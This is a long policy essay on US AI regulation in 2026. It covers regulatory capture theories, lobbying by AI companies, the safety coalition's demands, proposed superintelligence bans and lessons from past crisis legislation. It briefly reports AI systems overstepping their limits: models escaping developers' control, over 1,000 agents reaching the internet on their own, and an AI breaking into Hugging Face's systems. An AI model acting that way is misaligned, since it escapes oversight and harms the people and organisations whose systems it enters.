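The result also depends on the entrant being close to breaking even. If training its model costs $1 billion, the audit adds only 4 per cent, and investors prepared to lose hundreds of millions of dollars would probably pay for it. Delay may be a larger obstacle than fees. A company with enough cash for one year would spend about a quarter of that year on a 90-day wait before release.

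### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew plenty, and that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get costly rules removed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they opposed drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally while the bars were shut. Regulators were content too, because the law was easy to administer.

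Yandle thought such coalitions did best when public concern was widespread and the proposed solution moved money to an organised group. He also thought regulators preferred simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. Once a coalition had done the political work of getting a rule, its members would resist reform.

The theory predicts that AI laws will pass more easily when safety advocates and some large developers support the same text. The advocates would make the public argument, while the developers would care most about details that affect their competitors. The theory also predicts a preference for simple tests of which models a law covers, even if those tests become outdated.

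The details of a rule can affect which companies benefit, as in an older case that the economist Thomas Lyon recounts in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003). In the 1970s, producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists in supporting a rule that every new coal-fired power station must install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The rule applied even to stations burning low-sulphur coal from the West, so western producers lost much of their advantage. A limit on emissions would have let power stations choose cleaner coal instead.

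AI complicates Yandle's account because the same company can contain both groups. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees have no obvious reason to invent this fear, since they could lose their jobs if training stopped. But we can't infer from their fear which clauses their companies' lobbyists care about.

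### A mild law in place of a strict one

The second version of the self-interest argument is that companies act to head off stricter rules. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) modelled companies that voluntarily restrain themselves so that consumers will not find it worthwhile to organise for a law. It found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

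Lyon's main example is the chemical industry after the disaster in Bhopal, India, where a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. A later survey found that Americans trusted the industry about as little as the tobacco and nuclear power industries. The industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part, partly to head off government intervention. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

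Experiments suggest the tactic can work. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If people respond the same way to AI, the joint commitment that technology executives signed with Trump in September may have reduced the pressure for a law, whatever the signatories intended.

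A company can also support a mild law to head off stricter rules, although Maxwell and colleagues modelled voluntary action, not support for legislation. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that has advocated AI regulation, thinks AI executives are doing this. She argues that public fear has made it untenable for them to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

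Another invented example shows when this would pay. A mild law would cost a company $100 million, and a strict one would cost it $1,000 million. If the mild law rules out the strict one, the company gains from supporting it whenever

cost of the mild law < chance of the strict law × cost of the strict law.

Suppose a strict law would cost an AI company $1 billion, and a mild law that would head it off would cost $100 million. If the strict law has a 5 per cent chance of passing, its expected cost is $50 million, so the company should oppose the mild law. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers a week later and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the strict law's expected cost rises to $300 million. The company now saves an expected $200 million by supporting the mild law, even if nobody there has changed their mind about the danger of AI.

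The calculation changes if the strict law can still pass afterwards and replace the mild one:

| Situation | Expected cost without the mild law | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident; mild law rules out the strict law | $50 million | $100 million |
| After the incident; mild law rules out the strict law | $300 million | $100 million |
| After the incident; mild law cuts the strict law's chance to 10% | $300 million | $190 million |
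| After the incident; mild law leaves the strict law's chance at 30% | $300 million | $370 million |

With these numbers, the mild law is worth supporting only if it brings the chance of the strict one below about 22 per cent. Otherwise the company pays for the mild law and still faces nearly the same threat.

Congress cannot promise companies that a mild federal law will remain mild, because a later Congress can always pass a stricter one. A mild law can block stricter state laws if it contains a preemption clause, but it can head off a stricter federal law only by persuading people that Congress has dealt with the problem. It may even make a stricter law more likely if it creates an agency with expert staff and the power to demand information, since that agency can discover new dangers and give Congress a reason to act again. A company trying to head off strict rules should therefore prefer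 a law that leaves the regulator weak and poorly informed, so a company's proposal for a strong regulator is evidence against this motive.

### What AI policy experts expected

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulation. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and one was with a group. Thirteen were with American government staff, researchers and civil society experts, and four were with European and British civil society experts. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI models.

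Under the study's definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not regulatory capture if it benefits the public. The interviewer asked what companies wanted from AI policy, then presented a list of ways to influence it and asked which mattered most. Two researchers separately classified the answers, and two others settled the few disagreements.

Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others, or promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The prestige of technical experts and executives and influence over the media each came up in 7.

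Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers were not trying to build barriers around their products because they had not yet commercialised them successfully. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost billions of dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to meet the same standard and the large companies would not have to spend more.

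The study therefore supports the fear of weak rules more than it supports Stigler's account of barriers. But its sample was small and not random, and the counts record what experts thought important, not how often companies used each method. The prepared list may also have influenced their answers. Some of the reasoning is now out of date, though the argument about the cost of training holds up better. According to Karpf, Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026, so leading developers now have commercial positions to protect.

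Most interviewees did not think capture had already occurred, and Wei and colleagues caution against declaring it while the debate continues. They also note that companies sometimes allege capture for their own benefit. One of their examples is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which promised to donate to candidates who opposed regulation it considered misguided.

### An industry becomes an interest group

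Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that legislators who wait to learn more about AI may lose the power to regulate it. Officials can learn about many harms only after people start using a technology, but as more people use it, the industry becomes richer and better organised. By the time officials know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

Callander lists four sources of political power: the number of voters connected to an industry, public sympathy for its message, its money, and whether its supporters live where their votes matter. An industry can gain one without gaining the others. AI companies have far more money than they had in 2023, but the public's strong support for safety guardrails suggests that sympathy for the industry is limited. Callander's chapter is a theoretical argument that uses the cryptocurrency industry's large donations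 in the 2024 elections as its main warning.

Callander's argument gives Congress a reason to hurry that the companies leave out of their own appeals. Lehane warns that AI's capabilities will outgrow public institutions, while Callander expects the companies themselves to outgrow the politicians. If he is right, Congress should legislate early but be careful about letting the industry write the law.

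He also expects conflict inside the industry. The first companies to succeed gain political influence first and can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later entrants may then copy the leaders' methods to comply, leaving better approaches untried. A law written around the largest language models and the tests that suit them could disadvantage an AI company with a different design, even if that design was safer.

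His remedies include giving a dedicated agency authority early and preventing money, jobs and popular appeal from accumulating in the same companies. He would also welcome a politically divided industry, because rivals lobbying against each other would reveal more of what they know. By that reasoning, officials should be wary when all the leading developers agree on a text.

### Three replies

The companies' first answer is that they ask legislators to exempt small firms. Lawfare reports that Amodei cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose provisions apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An X post archived by The Code, apparently written by someone at Anthropic, says the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage. It adds that Anthropic has favoured testing frontier models more rigorously than less capable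 ones.

Revenue thresholds are good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, as the audit example shows, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well they work. A bill that Sacks attributed to Anthropic in October 2026 instead classified models as frontier if training them took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. In the post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His objection is reasonable if the threshold is fixed, because computing gets cheaper and more companies will cross it each year. Congress could address this objection by letting a regulator raise the threshold.

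Another answer to the self-interest case is that some proposals would most restrict the companies making them. The post archived by The Code describes a form of pacing that would slow the best models but not developers who are catching up. Whether this hurts the leader depends on how the limit works. Suppose the leader's model has a capability score of 100 and its nearest rival's has 80. Capping all scores at 110 this year would slow the leader exactly as much as capping everyone's improvement at 10 per cent, but it would let the rival catch up completely. Under the percentage limit, the leader could reach 110 and the rival only 88, widening the gap from 20 points to 22.

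Anthropic has also accepted some delay without a law requiring it. VandeHei and Allen report that it recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is better evidence than an essay, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was for safety, and slowing down may also benefit the company commercially. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

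Finally, a rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. DuPont, the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), volunteered in 1988 to stop making them after new evidence that they damaged the ozone layer. It was ahead of its rivals in developing replacements, and ordinary CFCs had become a low-profit product. Two years later, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and DuPont benefited most. Lyon, who tells the story in *Regulation*, still concludes that the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition.

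Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that Amodei wants to eliminate start-ups and open-source rivals. That claim cannot settle whether Congress should adopt Amodei's proposals. Fortune responds in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies in it. Legislators have to compare the harm a rule prevents with the competition it removes, and check whether another rule would prevent as much harm while removing less competition. Knowing the sponsor's interests helps them decide which clauses to examine.

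### How to tell self-interest from public concern

Most of what a company does in this debate fits either motive. An incident, for example, makes the danger look greater and a strict law more likely, so a frightened executive and a calculating one may both call for regulation the next day. The useful evidence comes from cases where the safer policy costs the company more:

- The company asks for duties that it does not already meet. If every requirement matches its existing practice, Salop and Scheffman's theory explains its support just as well as concern for safety does.
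- It supports rules that leave room for rivals to catch up, such as fees based on revenue, when these would protect the public equally well.
- It continues to support a strict bill that has a real chance of passing. A company that backs strict rules only while they are hopeless, then offers a milder substitute, is probably trying to head them off.
- Its support survives a fall in the political threat. If an election makes strict legislation unlikely while the technology remains just as dangerous, a company worried about safety should keep asking.
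- It accepts a law that legislators can strengthen later, and does not make its support depend on blocking stricter state laws.
- It wants assessors whom it cannot choose, dismiss or silence, even though they may publish embarrassing results.
- Its lobbyists ask for the same provisions in private as its executives do in public.
- It takes expensive precautions before any law requires them, and lets outsiders verify that it has done so.

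## The safety advocates' case: use the opening for rules that government sets

Safety advocates mainly want someone other than the companies to write the standards, so they do not have to decide whether the companies are sincere. On 16 September 2026, a week after Lehane's post, a coalition made that demand in a letter to the Senate's leaders, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the letter, published the text (ARI 2026).

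### The letter of 16 September 2026

Twenty organisations and five individuals signed. Some of the groups work on catastrophic AI risk, including Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Others are better known for different work. Consumer Reports tests products, Common Cause campaigns for government reform, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank concerned with marriage and children. The individuals included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable humans.

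The signatories listed what they called "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. The government, "not AI companies", must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models before a company deploys them, even internally. Congress must set a floor and let states go further. They also wanted whistleblower protections and more safety rules for children's use of chatbots, but left these out of the minimum. They did not ask for a pause or for new liability rules, which probably made it easier for such different groups to sign.

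The signatories gave two main reasons for keeping companies from writing the standards. First, they accused leading developers of repeatedly breaking the public's trust with products that endanger users, though they named no product. Their second reason, lack of information, is more persuasive. Companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, so neither the public nor legislators could tell whether a company was keeping its own safety commitments. A standard constrains a company very little if no one else can check whether the company meets it.

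The draft's duty of care helps explain why safety groups distrusted the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. It would have let each company decide first which precautions were reasonable, and the coalition wanted officials to make that decision.

The companies have most of the expertise, which makes this difficult, as Bores himself had acknowledged two weeks earlier. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) urged the frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They wanted the framework in addition to legislation. Still, Bores asked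 the companies to agree on a pace among themselves, then signed a letter saying that they could not be trusted to set the rules. These positions are compatible only if outsiders can actually verify the agreement and the agreement is temporary.

### Take a modest law and build on it

The advocates disagree about what to do when Congress or a state offers less than the minimum. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, for example, accepted a weaker law. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Wiener wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed the next year. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

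Advocates who would accept such a law argue that it gives people some protection right away and leaves the next legislature a text to improve. Legislatures have since made such improvements, according to a press release from Wiener's office at the California State Senate. New York built on SB 53 with the RAISE Act, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors. Wiener, Bores and their colleagues described their laws as the strongest that states had enacted "(so far)".

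A modest law can also supply the evidence for a stricter one. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and a government able to respond, all "in place before the next major incident". These measures would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but officials who had read two years of incident reports would know much better what a stricter law should require.

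Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, has welcomed a concession from OpenAI, a company he distrusts. He accuses OpenAI of weakening the California and New York laws, and the company subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas for an age of superintelligence. According to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Calvin called the paper's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting good ideas and hoped that the company would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

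OpenAI then endorsed the Illinois bill, including its mandatory audits. Calvin had expected it to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws, without audits. He was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, and thought the endorsement looked like a "deliberate reset" after a period of "reactive and haphazard" lobbying. His surprise is useful evidence because he had little reason to flatter the company.

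A state can copy another state's weak law as easily as it can improve on it. According to the same article, Lehane told Politico that he had modelled his state campaign on data privacy, where technology lobbyists obtained nearly identical laws across the country while Congress never passed a federal one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations.

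### When a weak law may be worse than none

The AI Now Institute argued against accepting too little regulation in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei had opposed the moratorium in a newspaper article and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, welcomed his opposition but thought his alternative could do as much harm as no regulation. They agreed that companies should have to disclose more, but feared that Congress would require some disclosures, forbid states from requiring anything stricter and then consider the matter closed, while the companies pointed to the law as proof that they were regulated.

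Their main example was facial recognition. Around 2019, many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using it, and several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting it. Washington state then passed a law with Microsoft's backing. According to Brennan and colleagues, the law provided for optional audits and consultation, far less than the ban campaigners wanted. The example does not show that Washington would have passed the ban if Microsoft had not backed the weaker law.

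AI Now wanted outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on the use of personal data to train models, and stronger antitrust enforcement. It later joined a coalition whose letter, published by the advocacy group Check My Ads, urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act. The signatories said that Congress should not remove state laws until it could offer "far stronger protections" in each area. The Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026) called any federal override without meaningful guardrails a "handout to Big Tech".

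In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, warned that the bill could "slam" the policy window shut. The draft would have displaced state laws on frontier AI, and it did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would therefore have needed another act of Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

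Calvin, who had welcomed OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits, said that Anthropic's federal draft made him "viscerally angry". His reactions are consistent, because Illinois added a duty and left every other state free to add more, while the federal draft would have removed existing duties and made new ones harder to create. Much of the dispute over whether to accept a modest law or hold out for a stronger one disappears once the two sides specify whether the law lets anyone strengthen it later.

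The remaining worry is that Congress will be satisfied with a modest law, even one that leaves the states free to pass their own. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that it might be, since even weak programmes reduced people's support for strict regulation. The state AI laws suggest otherwise, because two more states legislated within about a year of SB 53. But these were different legislatures, so New York's willingness to act is little evidence of whether California would have returned to the subject. To judge that, we need cases in which the same legislature faced the question twice.

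### Clean air and toxic chemicals

The first federal law on air pollution, the Air Pollution Control Act of 1955, paid for research and left control to the states and cities. California used that freedom to set exhaust limits for new cars from the 1966 model year. Carmakers, faced with the prospect of different rules in different states, came to accept federal limits, which Congress authorised in 1965. Two years later Congress overrode state exhaust standards but allowed California to keep stricter ones. In 1970, 15 years after the first law, Congress passed the Clean Air Act, one of the strictest environmental laws in the world. It created national air quality standards and ordered carmakers to cut their new cars' main pollutants by about 90 per cent within a few years.

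The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 looked much stronger at first, because it allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ban chemicals. But about 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there without a safety review. Before the EPA could order a company to test one of them, it usually needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to get without a test. To restrict a chemical, the agency had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection.

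In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA completed no other ban under the same provision until Congress rewrote the law in 2016, forty years after passing it.

Part of the difference was public attention. People could see smog, while harm from a chemical may take decades to appear and is hard to trace. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970. President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, who was likely to run against him, were also competing to offer the tougher clean air policy.

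The design of the laws mattered too. The 1955 act produced research that later Congresses could use, and California showed that stricter limits were practical. The 1976 act required the EPA to prove harm but denied it much of the information it needed to do so, and so produced few findings that might have pushed Congress to act. States could regulate many chemicals that the EPA had left alone, but few did so for the first 25 years. When more states began restricting chemicals in the 2000s, the chemical industry came to support a new federal law, much as carmakers had in the 1960s.

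So a weak law can be followed by a stronger one, but some weak laws make the stronger one much harder to pass. SB 53 resembles the 1955 act because it makes companies disclose information and leaves other states free to do more. Anthropic's leaked draft was closer to the 1976 act, because the government would have had to persuade a court before it could stop a model, and the states could not have filled the gap. But unlike the 1976 act, the draft required outside evaluators to assess companies' models, which could have produced useful evidence. How useful it was would have depended on the evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

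Two cases cannot show what would have happened if advocates had refused the first law. Chemical safety campaigners might have won a better act in 1978, or no act at all. Fifteen years was quick for air pollution, but it would be far too slow for AI if the technology is advancing as fast as Amodei believes.

### Did holding out work?

In mid-September 2026, the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. By 4 December, three more demanding bills were under consideration, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The three journalists called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The advocates who refused the September terms did well, at least in what the bills proposed.

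The effect of their refusal is harder to judge. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in between, which could explain most of the change, and no one had given the coalition a finished bill to accept or reject. Waiting also had a drawback, since none of the three bills had become law by early December. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of them, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed a simple incident-reporting requirement in September, officials might already have been receiving reports. Some of the coalition felt this urgency too. *Tell Congress*, a petition from Design It For Us, one of the letter's signatories, asks Congress to act before 2027.

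### Use the window for a halt

A third group of advocates thinks better testing would not remove the main danger. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (23 September 2026), Andrea Miotti wrote that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban because it considers superintelligence an extinction risk.

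The best argument for this position is that legislators may not get a chance to correct a weak AI law. They can strengthen a clean air law because smog harms people gradually and the public survives to complain. But MIRI (2026) argues that if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Testing helps only if the tests are reliable and people notice failures in time, and the summer's incidents gave reason to doubt both. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a case in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it.

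The argument depends heavily on MIRI's forecast. Someone who expects a superhuman system to fail first in smaller, recoverable ways has much less reason to prefer a ban to strict testing requirements.

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

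The Sanders bill's temporary pause would give companies a strong reason to want the agency running quickly, because they would have to wait for it. Under an ordinary testing bill, they can go on developing models while officials spend years writing rules. The former Rhode Island legislator Aaron Regunberg makes a similar case for moratoriums on data centres in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, calling them "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control. The social scientist Holly Buck replies that a moratorium would change where AI is developed and who gets to use it, but would not stop its development.

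Her objection applies to any halt in a single country, and most supporters of a halt accept it. PauseAI (2024) argued that individual countries should start immediately, but that nobody could expect one country to pause for long while others carried on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe uses of AI. But a treaty needs several governments to be willing at about the same time, and political support in Washington does not create support in Beijing. Even friendly governments have resisted. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban, but that his government said it was not the right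 approach.

A halt also needs a definition of what to stop, and definitions quickly go out of date. In October 2024 PauseAI wanted to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. By late 2026 many cheap and freely downloadable models had passed that level. Someone would have to keep updating the definition, so a ban would need an expert regulator as much as a testing law would.

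This overlap may explain why some supporters of a halt also back the more moderate programme. MIRI's Bourgon signed the coalition letter, and so did the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause. The SAFE AI Act now includes part of what they want, since it would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. But if Congress passed a testing law without such limits and then lost interest, these supporters would have helped to pass the kind of weak law that AI Now warned about.

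## The case against legislating while alarm is high

Opponents of legislating in 2026 fear that a frightened Congress will pass a bad law and then be unable to undo it, whereas AI Now feared that Congress would pass a weak law and stop there. The opponents include President Trump, Speaker Johnson, Senator Cruz and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They differ in their reasons and in what they oppose. Trump rejects new rules, Cruz has been negotiating some, and Cato would accept a "light-touch" law.

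### Competition with China

Trump's main reason is competition with China. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order on government access to new AI models. He told reporters he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. NDTV cites reports that Sacks had phoned to warn him the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in the race. The version Trump signed in June was voluntary and gave the government 30 days with a model before its release, compared with up to 90 in a leaked draft.

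An American law binds only companies within its reach. If it delays them by three months, Chinese developers come three months closer without becoming any safer, and Washington has less influence over what they do. Trump went further on 29 September, saying that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If he is right, even a short delay could be very harmful.

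The argument is much stronger against some laws than others. Pacing deliberately slows development. A 30-day test delays a release, but the company can train its next model in the meantime, and incident reports take almost no time. Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If, as Amodei reasons, democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, a large lead leaves room for more testing. Trump would need to show either that the lead is small or that a particular rule would use up most of it.

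### The companies' own responsibility

Trump also thinks the companies are better placed than the government to control their models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse AI. Sacks made a similar argument when he replied to Amodei that the companies could slow down without asking anyone.

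A developer knows more about its model than any official does, and it has a lot to lose from an accident. Developers also already face lawsuits. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action after its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

But a company that knows about a danger may not act on it. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had the information it needed and still did not prevent the incident. Trump cannot rely too heavily on the complexity of the models either, because his own alternative to legislation depends on outside auditors. If outsiders cannot understand a model well enough to regulate it, they will struggle to audit it too.

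### Distrust of a powerful regulator

Cruz had a different worry, that Warner's bill gave officials too much authority. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious. They will be blamed if they approve a model that causes harm, but rarely if they delay a useful one, because nobody can identify the patients whom a medicine developed with it might have saved. A power to block models would also pass to every future administration, including one that wanted to punish a company for its politics.

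Cato shares this distrust but does not conclude that Congress should do nothing. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warned after the November election that members of the new Congress were inclined toward "heavy-handed" regulation. Because any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, he saw a chance for a lighter law that addressed the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

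The administration's conduct complicates the argument. The White House presents itself as an opponent of controls, and its June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of "onerous regulations" among the administration's achievements and aims. Yet Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, a bill from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff that would require government approval before a model's release, as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. Officials who control releases informally need not publish their criteria, and a company has no clear way to appeal. Someone who distrusts regulators therefore has good reason to prefer a narrow statute that spells out the grounds for blocking a model.

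### Hasty drafting

Johnson's reason, as Duball reports it, is that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force, and that consensus had been "elusive". The bipartisan task force published its report in December 2024. If Congress had turned it into a detailed law, officials might now be enforcing rules that no longer fit the technology. Amodei made nearly the same point when he defended starting with transparency.

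Johnson could make this argument in any year. AI will probably be changing just as fast in 2028, so Congress can't use the argument to decide when to act. The argument better supports a law that sets general duties and lets an agency update the details. Cruz and Cato would object to that law because it gives the agency so much discretion. Legislators who don't trust the agency could limit its discretion by writing the details into the statute, but those details would become outdated as AI changes.

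### Romano and Coffee on laws passed after crises

Legal scholars have argued for two decades about whether a crisis is a bad time to write law, mostly using evidence from finance. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

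Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, examined the result in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She compared four of the act's requirements with the research available when Congress voted:

- **Independent audit committees.** Most studies had found no link between a fully independent committee and a company's performance.
- **Limits on consulting by auditors.** Most of some two dozen studies had found no sign that selling other services to a client made an accounting firm's audits worse.
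- **A ban on company loans to executives.** Many of these loans helped executives buy the company's shares, which gave them a stake in its success.
- **Certification of accounts by top executives.** The evidence on whether this helped investors was inconclusive.

Romano found that legislators had hardly discussed this research. Several of the remedies also predated the scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had tried to restrict auditors' consulting in 2000 but settled for weaker rules. In Kingdon's terms, policy entrepreneurs had attached their existing solutions to a new problem. Romano concluded that Congress should make the requirements optional, and that legislating straight after a scandal tends to produce poor policy.

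The cost of another part of the act supports her argument. Section 404 made companies assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. The SEC expected the work to cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fees. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million, including those fees.

Her evidence on benefits is less conclusive, because a study that finds no link between independent committees and profits is little evidence of whether the committees prevent rare, enormous frauds. *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan's review of the later research, found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that nobody could say how much of this the act had caused or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

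John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano and other critics in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He drew on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks lobby every year, while investors and taxpayers pay attention only after they have lost money. As evidence, Coffee notes that Congress passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 after the crash of 1929, Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 after the financial crisis. If he is right, the realistic alternative to a hurried law is usually no law, and the age of a remedy proves little, since the industry may have blocked a good proposal for years.

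Coffee used the term "regulatory sine curve" for the way regulation tightens after a crisis, then loosens as public attention fades and the industry recovers its influence. Dodd-Frank itself permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's check required by section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Romano's supporters can see that exemption as the correction of a mistake, while Coffee's can see it as a weakening of the law.

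A later case fits Coffee's account better. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that weaker standards and less assertive supervision after the 2018 law had contributed.

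Coffee chose cases in which a crisis led to a law, so they cannot show that legislatures never act in calm times. California passed SB 53 in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, and Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016 without a comparable disaster. The AI industry is also less united against legislation than the banks were, since some of its leaders want a statute. Still, many politicians share Coffee's view of Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told the Associated Press, in a report that ABC News carried.

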